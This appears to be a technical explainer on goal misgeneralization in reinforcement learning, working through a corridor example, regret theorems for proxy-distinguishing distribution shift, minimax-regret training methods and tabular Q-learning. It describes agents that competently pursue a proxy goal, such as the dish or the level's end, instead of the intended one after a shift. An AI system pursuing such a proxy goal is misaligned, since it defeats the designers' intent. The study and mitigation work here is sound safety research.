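# Proxy goals that separate from intended goals under state-distribution shift: formal models in reinforcement learning

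## Markov decision processes, proxy rewards and a corridor example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in a high total of a numerical signal, the reward. The *intended reward*, written R, is the reward function the designer wants the agent to maximise, chosen so that a high total means the agent has done the job well. A *proxy reward*, written R̃, is another function that agrees or correlates with R on the situations the agent visits in training. Those are only some of the situations the agent will meet, and a proxy may fit them as well as R does. When the situations change, either because the environment changes or because the agent starts to behave differently, behaviour that scores well on one function may score badly on the other.

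Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

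Video games are too complicated for exact calculation, so theorists work with much smaller environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze containing a mouse, a piece of cheese and a dish. The intended reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy reward is 1 for reaching the dish. In most training mazes, the cheese and the dish are on the same square. If we simplify the maze to a corridor, we can do every calculation by hand.

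### States, actions and returns

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents it as a loop. At each time step t = 0, 1, 2, …, the environment is in a *state* s and the agent chooses an *action* a. One step later, the agent receives a reward and enters a new state s′. The *transition probability* p(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking a in s. The Markov property means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat it as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s.

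The corridor's cells run from −5 to +5. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The intended reward R is 1 for a move into the cheese's cell and 0 for any other move. The proxy R̃ is 1 for a move into the dish's cell and 0 for any other move. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object. In training, the cheese and the dish are both in cell +5. After the shift, the cheese is in cell −5 and the dish is still in cell +5. Each of these layouts is a *level*, one environment from a family.

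The state must record the positions of the agent, the cheese and the dish. Otherwise, "1 for reaching the cheese" would not be a single function of state and action across both levels. Every state after the shift is therefore new. For example, the agent has no direct experience of standing in cell 2 with the cheese at −5, which is a different state from standing in cell 2 with the cheese at +5.

An agent maximises a sum of rewards over time, and the usual sum gives less weight to later ones. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, the *discounted return* is

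G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. For a task that ends, Sutton and Barto add an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields only zeros, so that one infinite sum serves for finite and endless tasks alike. Set γ = 0.9. An object on the fifth move is then worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656, because the first move carries no discount.

The *value function* v_π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. If the policy is to always walk right in the training level, the next move from cell 4 collects the cheese, so the value there is 1. The values at cells 3, 2 and 1 are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and the value at the starting cell is 0.656. Each value is the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state, which is the Bellman equation in its simplest form.

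Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a policy's *regret* in a level as the highest expected return that any policy achieves there, minus the policy's own expected return, both under the intended reward. In the training level, the right-walking policy has regret 0. After the shift, the best policy walks left and gets an intended return of 0.656. An agent that still walks right reaches the dish, which ends the episode with an intended return of 0, so its regret is 0.656. Its return under R̃ is still 0.656, as in training, so it is as good at reaching dishes as it was before.

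An agent can have large regret without harming anyone. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that most theory measures performance against the optimum and so cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a damaging one. They propose comparing the agent with a *baseline value*, the return when no agent is deployed. By that measure the dish-seeking agent in the corridor is useless but harmless, because the cheese also stays uneaten without an agent and the return is also 0. If the intended reward had put −1 on breaking the dish, the same walk would have had a return of −0.656, which is below the baseline, and a regret of 1.312. That would still not be a catastrophe by their definition, which uses a further reference value, the return of a trajectory unrelated to human preferences. Most of the theorems still bound regret.

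### Return as reward weighted by visits

The return is a sum over time. For questions about which states an agent visits, a sum over states is more useful, and one passes from one to the other by counting visits. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define the *occupancy measure* of a policy π as

μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

Here E_π is the average over runs of the policy, and the term in curly brackets equals 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. The measure is a count of visits in which later visits weigh less. Without the factor (1−γ), the counts over all state-action pairs would add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves in a lemma. The factor scales them to add up to 1, which makes μ_π a probability distribution.

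Laidlaw and colleagues scale the return in the same way:

J(π,R) = (1−γ) E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ]

Now replace R(sₜ,aₜ) by a sum over all state-action pairs in which the indicator picks out the one that actually occurred: R(sₜ,aₜ) = Σ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} R(s,a). The number R(s,a) does not depend on time, so it can move outside the sum over t. What remains inside is the definition of the occupancy measure, and the result is

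J(π,R) = Σ μ_π(s,a) R(s,a)

with the sum running over all pairs (s,a). The normalised return is the average reward over the pairs that the policy visits, each weighted by how often and how early it visits them.

In the corridor example, the right-walking policy takes the action "right" in cells 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 during training, and these state-action pairs have occupancy 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.0729 and 0.0656. They add up to about 0.41, and the other 0.59 belongs to the absorbing state after the episode ends. Only the move out of cell 4 earns a reward, so J = 0.0656 × 1 = 0.0656. This matches the earlier value of 0.656 multiplied by (1−γ) = 0.1. The two conventions therefore differ by a factor of ten at this discount. Papers use both, so a regret figure is hard to interpret without knowing which convention the paper uses.

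The identity is linear in the occupancy measure. One can therefore look for the best policy by looking for the best occupancy measure, with the reward function supplying fixed weights, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out reinforcement learning as a linear program on that basis. For proxies the useful step is subtraction:

J(π,R) − J(π,R̃) = Σ μ_π(s,a) [R(s,a) − R̃(s,a)]

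The term is zero wherever μ_π is zero or the two rewards agree. So two reward functions that agree on every pair a policy visits give that policy the same return, whatever values they take elsewhere. A designer therefore can't distinguish them by measuring that policy's return.

After the shift, R and R̃ differ on only two state-action pairs in the corridor: the move left from cell −4 to the cheese and the move right from cell +4 to the dish. The right-walking policy has occupancy 0.0656 on the move to the dish and zero on the move to the cheese, so the whole gap between its proxy return and its intended return comes from the move to the dish.

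A policy that is optimal for R may not be optimal for another reward function that agrees with R on the states the policy visits, because optimality also depends on what other policies could earn. Suppose a reward function equals R in the training level except that it gives a reward of 2 for entering cell −5. The right-walking policy never enters that cell and still earns 0.656, but an agent that walks left earns at least 1.31. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) derive the exact condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If one observes only the trajectories of an optimal policy, the reward on unvisited states can vary greatly, but the rewards for leaving the visited region may have to offset the rewards beyond it so that leaving does not yield a higher return.

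Agreement on every *reachable* transition is a stronger property. Every policy then earns the same reward under both functions, so the same policies are optimal. The corridor's training level has this property because the cheese and the dish share a cell, so no sequence of moves reaches one without the other. More training in that level therefore cannot provide evidence that the dish is the wrong goal. Only a distinguishing level, where some policy that is optimal for the dish does badly on the cheese, could provide it.

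### A wrong goal, a wrong reward or a loss of skill

An agent can miss the cheese after the shift for three different reasons.

- Goal misgeneralization: training rewarded the agent correctly, for the cheese alone, yet the resulting policy walks competently to the dish.
- Reward misspecification or mislearning: the reward itself favours the dish, because the designer wrote it down wrongly or because a model fitted to human data came out wrong, and the agent maximises it.
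- Capability failure: the agent loses its skill in the new level, wanders about or gets stuck, and reaches neither object.

Goal misgeneralization and misspecification can produce the same behaviour, since both agents walk five cells to the right. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. A misgeneralizing agent scores poorly (0 for the agent rewarded for the cheese), while an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly (0.656 for the agent rewarded for the dish). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can occur together, when a designer gives an imperfect reward and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

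It is harder to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a failure as a wrong goal only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally treat it as able to if a little further tuning would make it do so. They produced both failures in one system, an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it smoothly past all the obstacles and collected more and more negative reward. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. Standing still or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1 in that environment, so the agent did much worse with its skills intact than with its view flipped. In the corridor example,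 both kinds of failure score 0, but only because the dish carries no penalty.

This difference also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world's dynamics and a learned model of reward. Improving the dynamics model would normally reduce capability failures. If the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

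How often does a shift leave behaviour coherent? Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents in mazes with one rewarded object each, some of them on a second object afterwards, and then offered every agent pairs of objects it had never seen together. They gave each object a single score per agent and used the scores to predict choices they had held back. The scores picked out the more frequently chosen object in about 90 per cent of pairs. Nothing in the training reward called for such consistency. These are small mazes and simple objects, so the figure is no estimate for other systems, but it does count against the idea that agents mostly fall apart when the scene changes. (Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, which asks whether a reward-seeking agent or a mere fixed mechanism better explains the observed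 path.)

*GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn rewards from people, warns that a learned reward may take arbitrary values on states outside its training data. Skalse and colleagues note that if the training and deployment environments have very different reachable states, as in the corridor example, the learned reward in deployment depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. They also prove that the training data can leave the rewards in deployment undetermined even when the states are the same. Suppose the data constrain the reward only through expected returns, and the transition probabilities change for some state-action pairs. Then for any choice of expected rewards for those pairs in the new environment, some reward function gives those values and still fits the training data perfectly. The proof requires a reward that depends on the state an action leads to. If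 the reward depends only on the current state and action, as in the identity above, the expected rewards can no longer be chosen freely in this way.

The theory divides along the same lines. Some results concern a policy trained on the true reward. They cover which training levels can separate a proxy from the goal, and how shared parameters carry behaviour from old states to new ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, assume that the reward signal reliably favours the true goal even in distinguishing levels. Other results concern a frozen reward, written by hand or fitted to data before a policy maximises it. They cover linear reward models, regret bounds built from reward error and visitation, and reward models with low training error. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy applies to both handwritten and fitted rewards. They call R̃ a proxy if it correlates with R over the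 state-action pairs that some *base policy* visits, and they put no limit on how much the two differ where the base policy never goes. Their example uses average speed as a proxy for short commutes in traffic control, which works for ordinary driving.

Offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log of past experience, fits neither group neatly. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the problem in offline learning is missing coverage in the log, whereas the problem they study is a wrong reward. Reward-free exploration collects data before anyone has chosen a reward, and imitation learning copies an expert's actions without using one. Successor features, which store a policy's expected future visits separately from the reward, belong with the frozen rewards when the agent accurately predicts where it will go but puts the wrong weights on what it finds there.

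## Training levels that cannot tell the proxy from the goal

The corridor's training level is an extreme case, because the cheese and the dish always share a cell. A designer who suspected trouble could mix in some levels where they are in different cells. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a model with the share of such levels as a parameter, and used it to study how small that share can get before training no longer rules out an agent that goes for the dish.

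The model starts from an *underspecified Markov decision process*, an MDP with some of its details left open. All levels in a set Θ share the same states and actions, but each level θ has its own distribution I(θ) over starting states and its own transition probabilities T(θ,s,a). The definition does not include a reward, so one can apply both R and R̃ to the same levels and compare them. A *level distribution* Λ gives the probability of each level, and V^R(π;Λ) is the expected return of policy π under R, averaged over levels drawn from Λ.

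The policy observes which level it is in and can act differently in each, so a single policy can be optimal in every level. A policy's average regret is therefore the best average return minus its own average return.

### Levels with no signal against the proxy

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R̃ on that level is also optimal for R. It is *C-distinguishing*, for a constant C ≥ 0, if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best return under R. The corridor's training level is non-distinguishing. The level with the cheese at −5 and the dish at +5 is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.656, because walking to the dish there has a regret of 0.656.

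Every level belongs to one class or the other when C = 0, but if C is larger, some levels belong to neither because pursuing the proxy there reduces the return on the intended goal by no more than C.

A level can be non-distinguishing even when the two objects lie apart. If the dish is at +3 and the cheese at +5, no policy can get to the cheese, because reaching the dish ends the episode. All policies are then equally good under R, so the level is non-distinguishing, and an agent that heads for the dish loses no intended return. If the positions are swapped, no policy can reach the dish, so every policy is optimal for R̃, including one that walks left and never reaches the cheese. That makes the level distinguishing. But an agent that sets out for the dish reaches the cheese on the way and collects 0.81, the best possible intended return, so training there would not correct it. This is why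 Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full name "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

A *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift* is a change from a training distribution in which C-distinguishing levels have total probability α to a deployment distribution in which they have total probability β, with β > α. The worrying case is α near 0 and β near 1.

### A small loss in training and a large one afterwards

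Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize average return over the training levels. Real training stops short of the maximum, so in the model, training may produce any policy whose average return is within a threshold ε of it.

Theorem 1 assumes that returns under both rewards lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the training optimum is optimal for the proxy in deployment but loses more than βC of intended return there.

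The proof builds the policy level by level. In each C-distinguishing level, take a policy that is optimal for R̃ and falls more than C short under R; the definition guarantees that one exists. In each non-distinguishing level, take any policy that is optimal for R̃, which is then optimal for R as well. Now add up the losses. Non-distinguishing levels contribute nothing. In a distinguishing level the loss is at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1, so

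training loss ≤ α × 1 + (1−α) × 0 = α ≤ ε.

In deployment the distinguishing levels have weight β and each costs more than C, so the loss exceeds βC.

In the corridor with α = 0.01, one training episode in a hundred has the cheese at −5. An agent that always walks right to the dish earns 0 in that episode and 0.656 in each of the other ninety-nine. Its average return is 0.01 × 0.656 = 0.0066 below the optimum, or 1 per cent of the attainable return. After a full shift, with β = 1, it loses 0.656 per episode, a hundred times as much. If the distinguishing levels are alike before and after the shift, the loss grows by a factor of β/α.

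The theorem depends on the threshold when α is positive, however small. If training then found the exact optimum, the policy would have to go to the cheese in every level that could come up, and the theorem would not apply. When α = 0, the theorem applies even to exact optimisation.

The theorem shows that such a policy meets the training standard, but not that training will find it. The proof bounds the loss in distinguishing levels using only the fact that no policy can lose more than 1 there, so this step does not depend on the proxy. At α = 0.01, an agent that stood still or paced back and forth whenever the cheese lay to the left would meet the same standard, as would one that fetched the cheese every time. The theorem does not rank these policies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say explicitly that they characterise a possibility and leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a learning algorithm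 to settle on some solutions rather than others that score equally well.

### Training against the worst levels

If distinguishing levels are too rare to matter, one remedy is to change how often they appear in training. Under the *minimax expected regret* objective, an adversary picks the level distribution that maximizes the policy's regret, and training minimizes that maximum regret. Against this adversary, the dish-walker with a training loss of 0.0066 always gets the level with the cheese at −5, where its regret is 0.656.

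By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best intended return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret at most ε on every level distribution, including the deployment distribution. Conversely, a policy that is within ε of optimal under every level distribution must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

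This guarantee assumes that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels and that the true reward is available in them. Nobody needs to know beforehand which levels these are or what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward may well be wrong in such corner cases. The method cannot help if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, and for that case they point to work on agents that ask an expert when a situation looks unfamiliar.

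The policy must also be able to tell which level it is in. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, no policy has zero regret in both. Training against the worst mixture of such levels does not push the agent's regret on other levels below the regret that mixture makes unavoidable, even where the agent could do better, and the guarantee weakens by the difference.

An adversary that minimised the agent's return, instead of maximising its regret, could choose the corridor with the dish at +3 and the cheese at +5, where every policy scores 0 and there is nothing to learn. A regret-maximising adversary gains nothing from such levels, because the best achievable return is also 0 and so regret is 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a return-minimising adversary in mazes. For most training mixtures, levels with unreachable cheese filled around 80 per cent of the adversary's collection,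 against about 18 per cent of the ordinary levels it drew from, and the resulting policies performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

### Three gridworlds

The experiments use mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell has a 25 per cent chance of containing a wall, and each episode lasts at most 128 steps. The agent is a convolutional network, the type common in image recognition.

| Environment | Intended reward | Proxy | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
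|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese in that corner | cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish together | each placed at random |
| Keys and Chests | open chests, one key each | collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The classification is approximate. A random wall may cut off the cheese, and a level with ten keys may happen to have them all on the shortest route to the chests. In Keys and Chests, the two goals reward only roughly the same behaviour even in ordinary levels.

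The baseline method is *domain randomisation*, which draws each batch of levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the distinguishing share α from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹, with 0 and 1 for comparison, and trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They tested the agents only on levels from the distinguishing generator.

Domain randomisation failed in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1 per cent was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure with 2 per cent, but they did not try smaller shares. The agents that failed under domain randomisation were pursuing the proxy rather than playing badly in general, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones.

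Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, domain randomisation gradually stopped failing after the first 200 million steps, as one would expect if longer training lowers ε. The gains shrank at smaller values of α, where even after 1,500 million steps it did not match what most of the regret-based methods reached in 200 million. Those methods take longer per update because they also run the agent through candidate levels to score them. Their runs in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes, against 40 for domain randomisation.

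Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two regret-based methods. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels on which the current policy's estimated regret is high, and trains only on those. It can find a distinguishing level only by drawing one from the original mixture. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, so one distinguishing level can produce many similar ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return in each level. The researchers used either the highest return recorded on that level in any run or the exact value from a search algorithm. In Keys and Chests, the search evaluated 21,600 possible orders of collection for every level.

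In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimate was robust at α = 0.01, a tenth of the α that domain randomisation needed. ACCEL with exact values was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one level in a hundred thousand. Level replay with recorded returns was the least robust.

At α = 0 the main versions of both methods fail because neither can obtain a distinguishing level. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could move walls or the mouse but never the cheese. A version that could move the cheese freely worked even at α = 0. That success reflects the change rule as much as regret, because a designer who knows to move the cheese already knows a good deal about the proxy. The guarantee is also weaker for some cheese positions. Maps of performance by position show blind spots, cells where the agent doesn't collect the cheese although it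 finds it in most other places.

The worst failure came in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomisation when it used recorded returns instead of exact ones. The corridor shows how recorded returns can mislead. Suppose the level with the cheese at −5 enters the store and the agent walks right every time it plays there. The highest recorded return and the current return are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is 0.656. The level is then dropped from the store as if the agent had mastered it. Only a chance walk to the left would reveal the missed reward. In mazes with three chests, an agent is especially unlikely to get a high return by chance. ACCEL can also reshape its store more freely, which seems to have let it follow the bad estimates further.

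So Theorem 2 assumes a quantity that training cannot usually observe. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimated regret a fundamental challenge for these methods, because the level generator may fixate on tasks where the agent does badly through randomness, or overlook informative ones. One alternative is to train a second agent, an antagonist, to find out how well a level can be played. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this takes a lot of computation where learning takes many steps, so better estimates mean fewer levels examined. The same work criticises a score called learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. The score is 0 when the agent never succeeds, even if success is possible. For the dish-walker, this is again the level it needs to train on, with the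 cheese at −5.

*TRACED* (2025) corrects an estimate based on the agent's own value predictions by adding a term for errors in a learned transition model. With a suitable weight, this term gives a tighter bound on the worst estimation error. It seems unlikely to help in the corridor, where the agent can predict its moves perfectly but has never been to the other end.

### From permitting a failure to predicting one

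Theorem 1 depends only on α, β, C and ε, so it gives the same result for any two training set-ups that share these values. An experiment in Cheese on a Dish shows that these values leave out the way the maze is presented to the agent, which can strongly affect robustness. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one type of object is. The main experiments used six identical grids for the dish and one for the cheese, to deliberately push the agent towards the proxy. With one grid for each, all methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small α. Adding dish grids made domain randomisation much more prone to fail, although the mazes, rewards and α stayed the same. The extra grids added no information about the maze and only made the dish easier to learn from.

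The thresholds of 10 per cent and 1 per cent are specific to the networks, encodings and training lengths used. The 1 per cent figure also comes from an environment designed to favour the dish.

Brown and Young's maze experiments examine this tilt in more detail. An agent trained in mazes that contain only a red cross cannot learn whether redness or the cross shape earns the reward. Every training level is non-distinguishing for that pair of goals, so α is 0 and Theorem 1 allows either outcome. In practice, agents usually preferred shape to colour. Agents then trained on a second object kept some attraction to features of the first, and when the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young model these effects by representing each agent with a few numbers and simulating how each stage of training changes them.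 The model predicts choices between objects with good accuracy and extends to types of training sequence outside the data they fitted it to, but they first had to train 298 agents of the same kind in the same mazes.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, aim for a prediction from theory. They analyse an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all settings of a network's parameters and shifts it towards low regret as episodes accumulate. Its preference also depends on the *local learning coefficient* λ, a measure of complexity. Roughly, λ is low when a large volume of nearby parameter settings gives almost the same regret. After n episodes, the learner prefers a simple policy 1 to a better but more complex policy 2 when

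λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) × (G₁ − G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the two policies' average regrets in training. The left side is the advantage in simplicity. The right side is the cost in regret, and it grows with experience, so at some point the learner switches abruptly to the better policy.

A small α affects this formula through G₁ − G₂. In the corridor with α = 0.01, the dish-walker's extra regret is 0.0066. Suppose, for illustration, that the cheese-seeking policy is more complex by 200 units of λ. The learner then prefers the dish until about 390,000 episodes. With α = 0.001, it switches at about 4.7 million episodes, twelve times as many. If the two policies were equally complex, the learner would never prefer the dish. Unlike the condition α ≤ ε, this inequality shows which policy the learner prefers, and it includes a term for whatever makes the dish easier to learn.

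Elliott and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls, where they could compute regret exactly. They placed the cheese at random in 40 to 70 per cent of episodes and in the corner otherwise. In many runs, the agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ rose. Over 25 runs, the estimate averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages. For those runs, they had chosen the settings that most often produced two clear changes. With some other settings, the corner-seeking stage never appeared. If training had stopped during that stage, the agent would have looked like a case of goal misgeneralization, although it was on its way to the right behaviour.

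The formula describes the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that its link to the gradient-based training of actual networks is still open. Their proof also needs a condition that holds in deterministic environments but can fail in random ones. They estimated λ from networks that had already reached each stage, whereas forecasting a failure would require knowing beforehand which proxies a given network can represent easily, and how easily.

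## Why the learner must share parameters across states

Theorem 1 holds for unrestricted policies, so it covers even a learner that stores a separate decision for each state. It allows that learner to walk to the dish, but doesn't establish whether training would ever lead it there. The examples so far come from neural networks, so the failure may need *function approximation*, in which one set of parameters produces the values for all states and learning about one state changes the predictions for others. A *tabular* learner instead keeps one independent entry for each state-action pair. The corridor is small enough to check by hand whether training can lead a tabular learner to the dish.

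The test uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it makes the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where η is the learning rate. In a table this changes a single entry and leaves even very similar states alone, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The corridor has no randomness, so η can be 1, and each update then replaces the old entry with r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). A *greedy* agent takes the action with the highest entry.

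### One entry for every situation

Suppose first that the table is indexed by the agent's cell, the cheese's cell and the dish's cell. With eleven cells and two actions, it has 11 × 11 × 11 × 2 = 2,662 entries, all starting at 0. The agent explores at random until it finds the cheese at +5, and the entry for moving right from cell +4 becomes 1. Over further episodes, the discounted values spread back to cell 0, where "right" ends up at 0.656 and "left" at 0.531, because the agent has to retrace any step to the left. Training changes only 20 entries, two for each agent cell from −5 to +4 with both objects at +5.

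When the cheese is moved to −5, the agent looks up entries that training never updated, so both actions have value 0 in every cell. If the agent breaks ties at random, it wanders for 25 moves on average and ends at the cheese half the time, and its expected intended and proxy returns are both about 0.11. If it instead takes the first action in its list, and that action is "right", it walks straight to the dish.

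Training has no bearing on where that last agent goes in the shifted level, even though its behavior looks to an observer exactly like goal misgeneralization. If both objects had been at −5 throughout training, the entries for the shifted level would still be 0, and the agent would still walk right. Langosco and colleagues list as a precondition of goal misgeneralization that training be diverse enough to produce robust capabilities. Training on more levels would not give this agent such capabilities, because experience in one level never changes the table's entries for another.

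### Initial values as implicit goals

An untrained entry keeps the initial value someone chose for it. If every "right" entry starts at 0.01 and every "left" entry at 0, a greedy agent goes right in every level outside training, and any smaller positive gap would have the same effect. The initial table therefore acts as a hidden prior over goals, determining what the agent pursues until experience changes the entries.

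Initial values that depend only on the state can act like a change to the reward. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, where the potential Φ is a score for states. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) proves that two learners make the same updates from the same experience if one receives this bonus and the other instead starts with entries higher by Φ(s). Let Φ be the value of walking to the dish, which is 0.656 in cell 0, 0.729 in cell 1 and 0.590 in cell −1. The equivalent bonus is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0 for stepping right from cell 0 and 0.9 × 0.590 − 0.656 = −0.125 for stepping left. Starting the table at these values therefore has the same effect as penalizing steps away from the dish, even though the dish is not part of the reward.

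If learning stops before the shift, this prior has no effect, because both actions in a cell start at the same Φ(s) and remain tied. If learning continues, the prior steers the early moves until the agent reaches the dish, receives no reward and begins to lower the table entries that led there. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) states that shaping and initialisation have the same effect on learning only under unrealistically strict conditions, so the analogy is safest in a small table like this one.

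The overall level of the initial values also matters only once learning resumes, because a table of ones has the same ties as a table of zeros. Zero is a *pessimistic* start when rewards cannot be negative, because it is the lowest possible return. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng et al., 2020) gives a simple example with a single state and two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. A greedy agent that starts from zeros picks an action at random. That action's value then rises above the other's, so the agent repeats it forever.

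An *optimistic* start has the opposite effect. If every entry in the shifted corridor starts at 1, a step from cell 0 to cell 1 lowers the entry for "right" to 0.9, so next time the agent tries "left". Untried actions keep looking better than tried ones until the agent has found the cheese. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that an agent whose initial values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal at all, while an optimistic start makes that time polynomial in deterministic environments. In a 25 × 25 gridworld, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds that whether even a perfect potential helps depends on the initial Q-values. An agent with a pessimistic table therefore tends to settle for the first reward it finds, while one with an optimistic table has unfamiliarity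 as its goal for a while.

### A table indexed by the agent's cell alone

In the second run, the table's index leaves out the positions of the cheese and the dish. The table now has 22 entries, and training fills them with the same numbers as before. When the cheese moves to −5, the agent looks up the entries it learned in training and walks to +5. Even if it starts in cell −4, right next to the cheese, it walks nine cells to the dish.

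This time training does determine the behaviour. With both objects at −5 in training, the agent would walk left after the shift. It is a genuine case of proxy pursuit, and it comes from a table with exact values and no neural network. (Strictly, the proxy is the right-hand end of the corridor, since this table cannot register where the dish is. A table indexed by the distance and direction from the agent to the dish would follow the dish to other cells.)

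The mechanism is *state aliasing*, in which two situations that need different actions share one table entry. Whether this still counts as tabular learning depends on how the term is defined. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) observes that Q-learning on merged states is the same as ordinary table-based Q-learning on a smaller problem, except that it assigns actions to groups of states instead of single ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan classify merging as a form of function approximation. Under their definition, this example is consistent with the claim that goal misgeneralization needs function approximation, but it refutes the claim if "function approximation" means neural networks.

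Aliasing is also harder to train away than a shortage of distinguishing levels. Suppose three training levels in ten have the cheese at −5 and the dish at +5. An unrestricted optimal policy would fetch the cheese every time, but a policy that depends only on the agent's cell can't adapt its route to the cheese's position. Always walking right earns 0.7 × 0.656 = 0.459 on average. Reaching −5 first earns at most 0.656 in the shifted levels and at most 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 in the ordinary ones, where the agent still has to cross the whole corridor, so its average is at most 0.357. Mixing the two routes at random can't beat the better one, so always walking right is exactly optimal for this table.

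The learned values also depend on how the agent gathers its data. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning on merged states converges if the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action, but the resulting values depend on that policy, unlike in an ordinary table. In the mixture above, moving right from cell 4 earns 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in shifted ones. The entry for that move settles at 0.7 if the agent always walks right, and at 0.82 if it moves at random, because half of the random agent's episodes in shifted levels end at the cheese without that move. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) constructs small problems with merged states in which Q-learning can settle in either of two places, and one in which it first moves towards the better policy and then switches to the worse one.

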